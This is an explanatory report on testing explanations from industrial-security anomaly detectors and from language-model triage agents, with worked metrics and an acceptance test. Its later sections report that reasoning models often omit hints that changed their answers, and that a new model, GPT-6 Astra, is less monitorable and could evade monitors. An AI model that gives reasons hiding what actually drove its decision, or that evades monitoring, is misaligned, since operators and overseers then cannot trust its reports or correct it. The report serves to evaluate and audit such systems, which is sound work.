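Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, where she says complex and simple models often perform about equally well.

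Rudin gives the example of a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, with data that included cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which was easier with a model people could follow. The most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

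Her second argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because then it could replace the model. If the explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, the user does not know which 10 per cent is wrong. Even when it gives the same answers as the model, it may reach them in a different way. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal record, which could produce the same pattern. She adds that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs.

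She also argues that people find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts the model doesn't have. On the Sunday night at the water plant, an operator who could see that the detector did not use maintenance records would have known to allow for the new analyser.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a case where an opaque model may have put people at risk. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the official air quality index with another company's proprietary model. Rudin's earlier paper mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

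An imperfect explanation can still be useful, just as an imperfect detector can. If an attribution points to the right sensor nine times out of ten, the operator can check that sensor first and lose a few minutes the tenth time. But this only works if someone has measured how often the attribution is right and the operator can check the sensor independently. An imperfect attribution does not help an auditor who treats it as the actual reason for a shutdown.

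Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should put tested performance before explainability. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. This argument is weaker for plant security, because drug trials can enrol thousands of patients but a water company may never see a real attack on its own controllers. A detector's performance on simulated attacks is little evidence of how well it will detect a real one.

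The type of data matters too. Flow, level and valve position are the kind of meaningful inputs Rudin has in mind, unlike the raw contents of network packets. She accepts that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models too. So her case is strong for a detector that monitors the process and weaker for one that analyses raw traffic.

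A security company might also object that an intruder can read a readable rule. If the rule allows ten minutes for chlorine to rise, an attacker who knows it can stop after nine. Opaque models do not remove this risk, since attackers can probe them and post-hoc explanations can leak their thresholds, but a company should keep its rules confidential. (Rudin raises a commercial obstacle of her own: a vendor that charges for predictions has little reason to sell a model its customers could copy.)

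### Measured results on security data

Testing Rudin's claim would require comparing a readable model with an opaque one on the same attacks. Most recent work on industrial security instead compares opaque models with each other or with models that have some readable structure.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) take the second approach in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, C-MADF, first uses past records to estimate which events depend on which others. It then uses this causal model to build a map of permitted steps, which prevents the software from moving from a first alert to a countermeasure without collecting evidence. Two neural networks choose among the permitted steps. Training rewards one for stopping threats and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. A person decides if the networks disagree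 strongly or if the explanation's quality score is too low.

The researchers compared C-MADF with two neural networks and an ensemble of decision trees on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of laboratory attacks on internet-connected devices. The table's last column applies each false-positive rate to a plant that scores one window a minute.

| System | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | False alarms a day at one window a minute |
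| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% | 26 |
| Weighted XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 94.1% | 8.4% | 121 |
| BiLSTM (neural network) | 91.5% | 9.7% | 140 |
| DUGAT-LSTM (neural network) | 90.5% | 11.2% | 161 |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% | 855 |

C-MADF did better than all three competitors on both measures, so restricting the software's actions did not reduce accuracy here. But none of the competitors was a readable model, and the two networks inside C-MADF are also opaque. An engineer can see which steps the map permits, but not why the networks chose one of them. The last row is also less impressive than it looks, because without its causal model, C-MADF raised at least five times as many false alarms as ordinary detectors. The causal model is therefore partly making up for a weakness in the rest of the design.

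Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 99.7 per cent, meaning that nearly all of C-MADF's alarms were real. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and their figures imply that about 85 per cent of the test cases were attacks. In the earlier cost example, with ten attack windows a year, the same detector would produce about 9,460 false alarms and fewer than ten true ones. The operator's check would have to raise the odds that an alarm is real nearly a hundredfold to justify a shutdown.

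Zhang and colleagues' explanation score for C-MADF also deserves some caution, because the software calculates it entirely from its own behaviour and no operators took part in the tests. The score combines the model's confidence with the clarity and completeness of the explanation. Clarity scores higher when the explanation concentrates on a few inputs, and completeness scores higher when it covers a variety of inputs. The researchers describe the score as a measure of the system's internal reliability and do not claim that C-MADF is ready for use.

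Detectors built on plant connections give some support to Rudin's view. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds measures of how far the readings violate conservation laws. On BATADAL, a simulated water network, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected, was 0.979, against 0.946 for the comparison model. It detected attacks after 1.44 hours on average instead of 1.61, and the physical measures contributed most to the result. A readable ingredient made this opaque model better. (With detection taking well over an hour, a few seconds for an explanation hardly matter.)

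Simplifying the graph can also help. *Graph Optimization via Decoupled Edge Tuning for Efficient Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) adjusts which sensors the model connects. On five industrial datasets, it improved a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above normal operation by up to 17.32 per cent and cut testing time by 7.21 per cent. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with Carnegie Mellon, trains a sparse graph only on connections that physically exist. KASTEL claims that it detects attacks about as well as leading methods, with fewer parameters and little delay, but its project description gives no figures. All these results come from the systems' designers, and designers rarely publish comparisons that their own systems lose.

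A graph learned from data is harder to interpret. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector that learns connections between sensors, controllers and network devices, and explains alarms using "attention", the weight the network gives to each connection. Rudin's objection to attention maps for images applies here: they show which parts of the input a network gives weight to, but not what it does with that information. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) makes more cautious claims about its attributions for SWaT. Its graph shows which signals depend on each other but has no direction, so an engineer needs the control logic and the order of events to work out what caused what.

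### What benchmark scores can hide

A large dataset may contain very few attacks. According to Communications of the ACM, a detector from the University of Bristol found all but one of 41 anomalies in SWaT's 946,722 records. Each anomaly changes the detection rate by more than two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The count of detected anomalies also leaves out false alarms. Results on one dataset may not hold on another, and Gümüş (2026), who compared five deep-learning models, found that earlier studies lacked a general framework for comparing models across several datasets.

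A dataset on which opaque models get everything right cannot show that they are better than simple ones. A high overall score can also hide failures on rare attacks. Ayan and colleagues trained two neural networks on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 benchmark, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. But the networks found only 33 and 23 per cent of the attacks in which an ordinary user gains full control of a computer. The dataset has just 52 such attacks among almost 126,000 records, so a readable model could miss all of them and its overall accuracy would hardly change.

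Near-perfect scores can also come from a flaw in the data. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) developed Trustee, a tool to look for such flaws. Trustee trains a decision tree to imitate an opaque model's answers, adds cases where the two disagreed, and trains the tree again. It then prunes the tree to the branches that handle most of the traffic, so an engineer can read them.

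The researchers applied Trustee to published detectors with excellent scores. One distinguished virtual private network traffic from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, but the tree showed that it relied on a few bytes that differed because of how the dataset's creators had recorded the two kinds of traffic. Another recognised attacks that exploit Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. Its training examples all behaved in much the same way, and it failed on new Heartbleed attacks that behaved differently.

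Trustee's results support both explaining opaque models and choosing readable ones. A post-hoc explanation revealed errors that accuracy figures did not show, so explaining an opaque model can clearly be useful. But if a small tree can reproduce a detector's answers, the detector's complexity was adding little on that dataset. A readable model would have learned the same flaw from the same data, but an engineer would have been more likely to notice it.

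A company buying a detector can ask the vendor to train a small decision tree on the same data and report the missed attacks and false alarms for both models. If the tree does almost as well, an engineer should read it. The company may not need the opaque model if the tree uses sensible signs of an attack, but neither model's score can be trusted if the tree relies on a quirk of the data that gives away the label. If the opaque model detects attacks that the tree misses, the company can decide whether those extra detections are worth the work of explaining the model and testing the explanations.

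## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A company that keeps an opaque detector should test the detector's explanations before an operator relies on one to isolate a controller. The company has to test both fidelity (whether an explanation matches the model) and correctness (whether it points to the equipment that an intruder or a fault affected), because an explanation can have either without the other.

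### A faithful explanation can name the wrong sensor

*From Graphs to Gradients* uses an example from SWaT, the small research water plant, in which an attacker fixes the feed tank's level reading at a low value, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. Suppose a detector's score barely responds to the frozen level reading but rises sharply because water has been flowing in for too long. An attribution that ranks the inflow first describes the model correctly, but an engineer who follows it will check a flow meter that is working. If the attribution instead ranks the level sensor first, it identifies the attacked sensor only by luck, because that reading had little effect on the score.

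Fidelity is much easier to test than correctness. The company needs only the detector and some alarms, and it can use false alarms, which are plentiful. Testing correctness requires attacks or faults with a known cause, which the company usually has to stage.

Researchers don't always separate an explanation's fidelity to the model from its correctness. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) promise fidelity, but they score their method by how often the manipulated sensors appear near the top of its list, which measures correctness. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) separates the two more carefully. Its attributions show how the detector's score changes when the software replaces a sensor's readings, and the paper states that they don't necessarily identify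 a physical cause.

### Surrogate agreement

Some products explain a detector with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. The obvious test is to run both on the same windows of data and count how often they agree:

Overall agreement = windows where both give the same answer ÷ all windows

Alarm agreement = windows where both raise an alarm ÷ windows where the detector raises an alarm

In this invented example, the two models agree on 9,900 of 10,000 windows, but the surrogate reproduces only 40 of the detector's 120 alarms.

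| | Surrogate: alarm | Surrogate: no alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector: alarm | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Detector: no alarm | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Overall agreement is 99 per cent, but alarm agreement is only 33 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure for an explanation that fails on two out of three alarms. The company should also check the surrogate's own alarms, since the detector raised no matching alarm for 20 of the 60.

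The local surrogate in LIME predicts scores for altered copies of one alarm, so the test for it is the average squared error, with more weight on the copies closest to the original:

Local error = Σ wₘ × [f(xₘ) − g(xₘ)]² ÷ Σ wₘ

Here f is the detector's score, g is the surrogate's, and wₘ is the weight of copy m. For the drain-valve alarm, with equal weights, misses of 0.10 give an error of only 0.01. The surrogate also falls on the right side of the alert threshold for all four combinations, but it doesn't show that the alarm needed both conditions. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to reject an explanation, but an explanation can agree closely with the model and still leave out the actual reason for its decision.

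### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with normal values and runs the detector again. If those inputs mattered, the score should fall steeply:

Dropₖ = f(x) − f(x with its top k inputs replaced)

For the drain-valve alarm, replacing the flow with a typical value lowers the score by 0.70, and closing the drain lowers it by 0.50. The test needs a comparison in which the software replaces randomly chosen inputs, because the score may fall whichever inputs it replaces. The test can also understate the role of an input that has a duplicate. If two flow meters sit on the same pipe, replacing one reading may hardly change the score even though the model uses both.

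*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) reports deletion tests of six explanation methods on four neural networks that find malicious Android apps and PDF files, and vulnerable source code. The researchers removed the top-ranked inputs step by step and measured the area under the curve of the remaining score, where a smaller area means a better explanation. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input on the way from a neutral input to the real one, averaged 0.431, compared with 0.582 for LIME and 0.823 for SHAP.

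Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals, while LIME and SHAP only require the ability to run it. A vendor can use either kind of method, but a buyer can often use only the second kind. Warnecke and colleagues recommend methods that use the model's internals where possible, so a buyer should ask for that access or have the vendor compute these explanations under the buyer's supervision.

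The choice of replacement value matters a lot in a plant. Warnecke and colleagues mostly set removed inputs to zero, which makes sense when zero means that an app lacks a permission. In a water plant, zero flow while the pump is running is a sign of trouble, so the score might go up. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting* uses the sensor's median from the training data, but a typical daytime flow is just as implausible at night with the pump off.

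Mishra and colleagues look for normal periods in which all the other sensors read much as they do now, and borrow the missing sensor's values from those:

Attribution of sensor j = average over K similar normal windows of [f(x) − f(x with sensor j's values from that window)]

Using a sensor's usual values instead of values that fit the rest of the plant provably distorts the result by at most L × W, where L is the most the score can change per unit of change in the sensor and W is the distance between the two sets of values. The distortion can therefore be large for sensors that depend heavily on others. The method borrows fitting values from a similar normal period, but there may be no such period once an attack has disturbed half the plant.

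### Stability

An explanation that changes from one run to the next is of little use to an operator. Warnecke and colleagues measured this by running each method three times on the same input and comparing the lists of top inputs:

Overlap = inputs that appear in both top-k lists ÷ k

Integrated gradients and the two other methods with access to the model's internals gave the same list of top inputs every time, an overlap of 1. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security data, never averaged more than 0.5. On a detector that reads the raw code of apps, SHAP's overlap was only 0.007, although some of those apps have more than half a million inputs. Lists for a plant with 51 sensors and actuators should overlap more, partly because two random top-ten lists would have an overlap of about 0.2.

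Repeating the calculation isn't enough, because sensor readings are never exact. The company should also make small changes to the readings and see whether the list survives:

Stability = average over M altered copies of the overlap between the original list and the copy's list

The changes should stay within each instrument's measurement error, for example 1 per cent for a flow meter, and should not alter the states of on/off valves. Copies whose score jumps should be left out of the average. If a tiny change moves the score from 0.60 to 0.90, the model itself is unstable, and a faithful explanation ought to change too. A high average proves little by itself, because a method that always named the chlorine analyser would be perfectly stable.

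Warnecke and colleagues also checked whether a method gives a usable answer for every input. For one harmless app, SHAP returned only zeros. Altering harmless apps rarely changed the detector's verdict, so SHAP had nothing to compare. An infrastructure company could have the same problem when it wants to know why its detector missed an attack.

### Agreement between methods

If SHAP and LIME name the same sensors, an engineer may feel more confident in both. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. From the interviews the researchers derived six measures:

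- Feature agreement is the overlap between two top-k lists.
- Rank agreement counts only the inputs that hold the same position in both lists, divided by k.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared inputs that push the score in the same direction in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of inputs, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.
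- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order.

Suppose one method lists, in order, flow, valve and chlorine, and another lists valve, flow and tank level. Feature agreement is two thirds, but rank agreement is zero. An operator who checks all three items would barely notice the difference, but one who has time for only the first would go to different equipment depending on the method.

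Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some predictions. The methods disagreed more on text, which had far more inputs, and rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on images divided into larger regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the data, and methods could easily disagree when explaining a model of a plant with 51 inputs.

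The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because some measure how sensitive the score is to a small change and others measure how much an input contributes compared with a normal reading. Agreement is weak evidence too that an explanation is right, because LIME and SHAP both rely on altered copies of the input and can fail for the same reason. A vendor could also raise agreement deliberately, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes it a goal in training the model. A deletion test settles a disagreement better than a vote among methods.

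### Fung and colleagues' tests on industrial attacks

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2024) provides the most useful evidence on correctness. Earlier claims were based on very few attacks. One team correctly located eight of ten SWaT attacks using a few of the largest prediction errors, and another examined only two attacks.

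Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators. Of these, 43 came from SWaT and 24 from WADI, a research water distribution system; both systems are in Singapore. The other 89 came from a simulation of a chemical process, in which they altered each sensor and actuator by two to five standard deviations. They excluded 11 other simulations that triggered a shutdown.

They trained five detectors, two of them statistical. AR predicts each reading from that sensor's own past, and PASAD measures how far each signal departs from its usual pattern. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM). Each predicts the plant's next state from the previous 50 time steps and raises an alarm when the average squared error is too large.

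The simplest explanation ranks sensors by their errors at the moment of the alarm. For the neural networks, the alarm score is the average of these errors. The ranking therefore matches each sensor's contribution to the score exactly, but the top-ranked sensor was still the wrong one most of the time.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right sensor or actuator first | In the top five | In the top ten |
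| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AR | 128 | 10 (8%) | 30 (23%) | 45 (35%) |
| PASAD | 130 | 24 (18%) | 43 (33%) | 61 (47%) |
| CNN | 103 | 40 (39%) | 59 (57%) | 70 (68%) |
| GRU | 86 | 26 (30%) | 54 (63%) | 62 (72%) |
| LSTM | 113 | 27 (24%) | 62 (55%) | 75 (66%) |

The statistical detectors did worst, probably because they treat each sensor separately. When a manipulation affects other equipment in the plant, these detectors are likely to flag that equipment too.

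The researchers then tried eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and LEMNA. To compare plants of different sizes, they used the average relative position of the manipulated sensor:

AvgRank = average over all manipulations of (position in the list ÷ number of inputs)

In a preliminary test, the researchers changed one input so that it was the only source of error. For the CNN on SWaT, SHAP ranked the changed input 2.6 on average, while ranking by errors placed it at 16.4. But on the full set of attacks, at the moment of the alarm, ranking by errors did better. Its AvgRank for the CNN was 0.187, against 0.224 for SHAP and 0.246 for LEMNA, where lower is better and a random order would give about 0.5. A method that can find a single isolated change may therefore fail in a plant where many components affect one another.

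Fung and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. The first is the timing of the alarm. If the detector raises it within the first 50 time steps of an attack, much of the data the explanation uses is from before the attack. If the alarm comes much later, the manipulation has disturbed other equipment, which now looks abnormal too. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor and triggered a shutdown sequence. The error on that sensor was too small to set off the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted.

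For the CNN, SHAP's AvgRank was 0.279 for alarms in the first 50 time steps, 0.113 for the next 50 and 0.182 after that. Only 10 of the 103 alarms fell in the middle period, when SHAP did best. When the researchers used data starting exactly when the attack began, LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112. Nobody knows the starting time during a real attack, but an engineer can try different ones afterwards on stored readings. This also works for attacks the detector missed, for which LEMNA's AvgRank was similar (0.106).

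The other reason is the kind of manipulation. With the favourable timing, LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN was 0.085 for sensors and 0.034 for actuators with continuous settings, but 0.291 for on/off equipment such as valves. The methods treat "open" and "closed" as ordinary numbers, which probably explains the difference. Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones. LEMNA also did much worse when the attacker changed several things at once, with an AvgRank of 0.252, compared with 0.070 for a single change.

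Slow changes were harder still. In the chemical simulation, the researchers compared sudden falsifications with ones that grew gradually to the same value. The CNN took 1,232 seconds to detect the gradual ones, compared with 200 for the sudden ones. LEMNA's AvgRank at the alarm was 0.551 for the gradual ones, slightly worse than a random order, compared with 0.117 for the sudden ones. Only five cases allowed this comparison, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a slowly drifting chlorine analyser would give a detector much the same data as a gradual falsification.

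Averaging the prediction errors, LEMNA and a measure of the model's sensitivity worked better than any one method alone. The average gave more weight to LEMNA and the sensitivity measure for actuators, and it worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. An operator who is about to isolate a controller can usually wait that long.

### Newer methods for water plants

In *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tried to account for interacting equipment by fitting a local surrogate that weights each input and each pair of inputs. This should suit a case like the drain-valve alarm. They tested the method on an LSTM detector, averaging the attributions over the 50 time steps after each alarm.

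| Method | SWaT, all attacks: right first | SWaT, several inputs attacked: right first | WADI, one input attacked: right first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New method (better setting) | 6.8% | 25.0% | 56.1% |
| SHAP | 6.3% | 10.0% | 70.7% |
| LEMNA | 6.2% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| LIME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Avdalović and colleagues emphasise an improvement of about 20 per cent in average rank on attacks that manipulate several inputs, but this covers only the eight such attacks that the detector found in SWaT. Over all SWaT attacks, SHAP had the better average rank, 0.291 against 0.338. The gap between the plants is more striking than the gap between the methods. SHAP's first choice was correct in 6 per cent of cases on one water system and 71 per cent on another, though the second figure leaves out attacks on several inputs. A vendor's result from another plant is therefore weak evidence of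 how well a method will work at the buyer's own.

*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) makes much bolder claims. It builds a causal model of the plant and reports a computing time of 12.7 milliseconds and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.837. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the true cause's position in the ranking. A method that ranked the true cause first two times out of three and second otherwise would score about the same. Both figures come from the method's designers, and the score is far above what others have found on similar data, so a buyer should see both results reproduced before relying on them.

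Mishra and colleagues also report better results for their method on SWaT, but their scoring measures may be more valuable than the method. One multiplies each hit by the sensor's share of the total attribution, so a correct sensor that ranks first with only 10 per cent of the total scores 0.10. Another measures how early a correct sensor enters the top three and how long it stays there. If an attack lasts 20 minutes and a correct sensor first appears in the top three after five, the earliness score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If a correct sensor is there for ten of the 20 minutes, the persistence score is 0.5. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.6. An operator would notice both late and intermittent identification, and a list that keeps changing is hard to act on.

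Explanation methods rank differently in office security and in industrial plants. Warnecke and colleagues, who studied office security, rated integrated gradients among the best and LEMNA among the weakest. In plants, Fung and colleagues found LEMNA among the best and integrated gradients no better than a simpler measure of sensitivity.

### An acceptance test

Explanations can be manipulated, so a company should not accept a vendor's explanations as evidence that the detector works until someone independent of the vendor has tested them. The following test assumes that the operator's screen shows five inputs per alarm.

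| Measure | Which alarms | Reject the explanation if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm agreement (only for surrogates) | All alarms from a period that the vendor did not use for training | The surrogate misses more than 10% of them, or more than 10% of its own alarms match none of the detector's |
| Deletion, with replacement values from similar normal periods | At least 100 recent alarms, false ones included | Replacing the five named inputs lowers the score less than replacing five random ones in more than 5% of alarms |
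| Stability | The same alarms, with 20 slightly altered copies of each | The average overlap of the top-five lists is below 0.8 |
| Correctness | At least 60 staged attacks and faults | The affected equipment is missing from the five named inputs in more than 10% of cases |

Strong disagreement between methods is a good reason to look at an alarm more closely, although agreement between them is not on the list. The limits are a matter of judgement. A useless explanation would do worse than random inputs about half the time, so a limit of 5 per cent is not harsh.

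A small survey by Fung and colleagues gives some support to the limit for correctness. They asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists of inputs from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A five-input list that missed the cause 10 per cent of the time averaged 4.1, and one that missed it 30 per cent of the time averaged 2.6. Most of the seven worked in security engineering or management, so control-room operators might answer differently.

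A test with few staged cases is easy to pass by luck. An explanation that misses the cause 20 per cent of the time would pass a test of 20 cases, with two misses allowed, about one time in five. With 60 cases and six misses allowed, it would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

The cases should include on/off equipment, slow drifts and several simultaneous changes. The company should look at the results for each kind separately. A simulator is better than a recording with altered values because the rest of the plant in a recording doesn't react to the change.

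None of the five detectors in the Fung study would have passed the correctness test with a ranking by errors, because even the best one missed the manipulated equipment in 37 per cent of cases. A company should therefore expect many products to fail. If an explanation fails only on correctness, engineers can still use it to find mistakes in the detector, but the operator's screen should not present it as the location of the attack. An explanation that fails on alarm agreement, deletion or stability should not be used. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the company has to repeat the test whenever the vendor retrains the detector.

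## Checking the reasons a language-model agent gives

Many security tools now use a large language model to explain alerts in prose. These explanations do not contain a list of five inputs that a company could put through the acceptance test. Some of these tools are agents, meaning that the language model can also search logs, query other software or trigger a response.

Ndichu and colleagues cite a ten-month study of 45 security analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4. The largest group of queries, 31 per cent, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they saw and made the important decisions themselves. Newer designs automate more of the work. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a research system in which a language model generates several hypotheses about an attack and the software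 then selects a response within policy limits.

### Where the prose comes from

The explanation an operator sees may be a summary of an attribution, a justification written after the decision, or a chain of thought. These can read alike, but they provide different evidence about why the software made its decision.

| Text | How it arises | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
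| Summary of an attribution | A language model rewrites the output of a method such as SHAP | Which inputs the attribution ranked highest | Anything about the detector that the attribution missed |
| Justification after the decision | A language model receives the alarm or verdict and writes reasons for it | Facts that support the verdict | That those facts led to the verdict |
| Chain of thought | A model writes out intermediate steps before its answer | Steps that may have shaped the answer | That nothing else shaped it |

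A language model's summary of an attribution can add errors. For the drain-valve alarm, SHAP gave flow 0.50 and the valve 0.30. A language model might summarise this as "Someone has opened the drain to empty the tank", which adds a person and a motive that are not in the attribution. If the attribution names the right equipment in 90 per cent of alarms and the summary reproduces it correctly in 95 per cent, the operator reads the right name about 86 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

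A justification written after a decision cannot have caused it. It may still be accurate, particularly if the same model made the decision, but that needs testing. A chain of thought written before the decision is more likely to have influenced it, because a language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. However, much of the model's computation never appears as text, so the answer can depend on something the chain of thought leaves out.

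### Changing an input

Researchers call the fidelity of written reasons "faithfulness". The basic test is to change something in the input and see whether the decision and the stated reason change together.

| | The stated reason changes | The stated reason stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision changes | The explanation may be faithful | The explanation omits something that mattered |
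| The decision stays the same | The text follows the input, but the decision may not depend on it | The input probably did not matter |

Suppose a company takes 200 past alerts for which its agent recommended isolation and adds one line to each: "The previous shift closed this alert as a false alarm." The agent now recommends no action for 60 of them, and its explanation mentions the added line in 21 of those 60 cases:

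Faithfulness rate = changed decisions whose explanation mentions the added line ÷ all changed decisions = 21 ÷ 60 = 35 per cent

In the other 39 cases, the operator would read about flow and chlorine, even though the added line had probably changed the recommendation. The company should also run the original alerts twice, because some recommendations may change by chance.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes tests for models that triage money-laundering alerts at banks, and these would also suit security. One test removes a piece of evidence listed as critical in the model's explanation. The model should then stop citing that evidence and adjust its reasoning or decision. Another test makes changes that should not matter, such as reordering equivalent transactions, and measures how often the decision stays the same.

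### What reasoning models leave out

Anthropic published an influential study of this kind in 2025. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

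Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with no clear link to model size or the length of the reasoning.

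| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Influenced cases in which the reasoning disclosed the hint |
| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which changed the order of the options, influenced too few answers for a useful comparison.)

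The two lowest rates are the most worrying for alert triage because a ticket often contains an earlier verdict on the same alarm or a senior colleague's opinion, which resemble the first two hints in the table. The percentages may not carry over from exam questions to security alerts, but a company can measure its own rates with the added-line test.

An operator who sees only the final answer could miss an influence that is visible in the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of influenced cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

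The absolute rates are uncertain. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure, and the provider may have updated the model between the two studies.

What the test measures is also disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that looking for certain words can mislead, because a text may repeat a hint that had no influence. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, but an operator deciding whether to isolate a controller still needs to know whether a colleague's note changed the agent's recommendation. Otherwise, she may count the note and the recommendation as two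 independent opinions.

### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

An incomplete chain of thought can still help people catch a model doing something it shouldn't. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect such behaviour from what the model writes, including its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card as reporting a "substantial decrease".

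These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its usual behavior. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

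Astra uses looped transformers, which run data through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing it out as text. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

A security product can therefore become harder for an infrastructure company to supervise when the vendor switches to a newer model, even if the new model behaves better on average. A vendor's assurance that operators can read the agent's reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard. The company should repeat its tests after every change of model, as it would for a retrained detector.

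### Whether a justification predicts the next decision

Researchers can also test an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements on cases from health, business and ethics, with reasons. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

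Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

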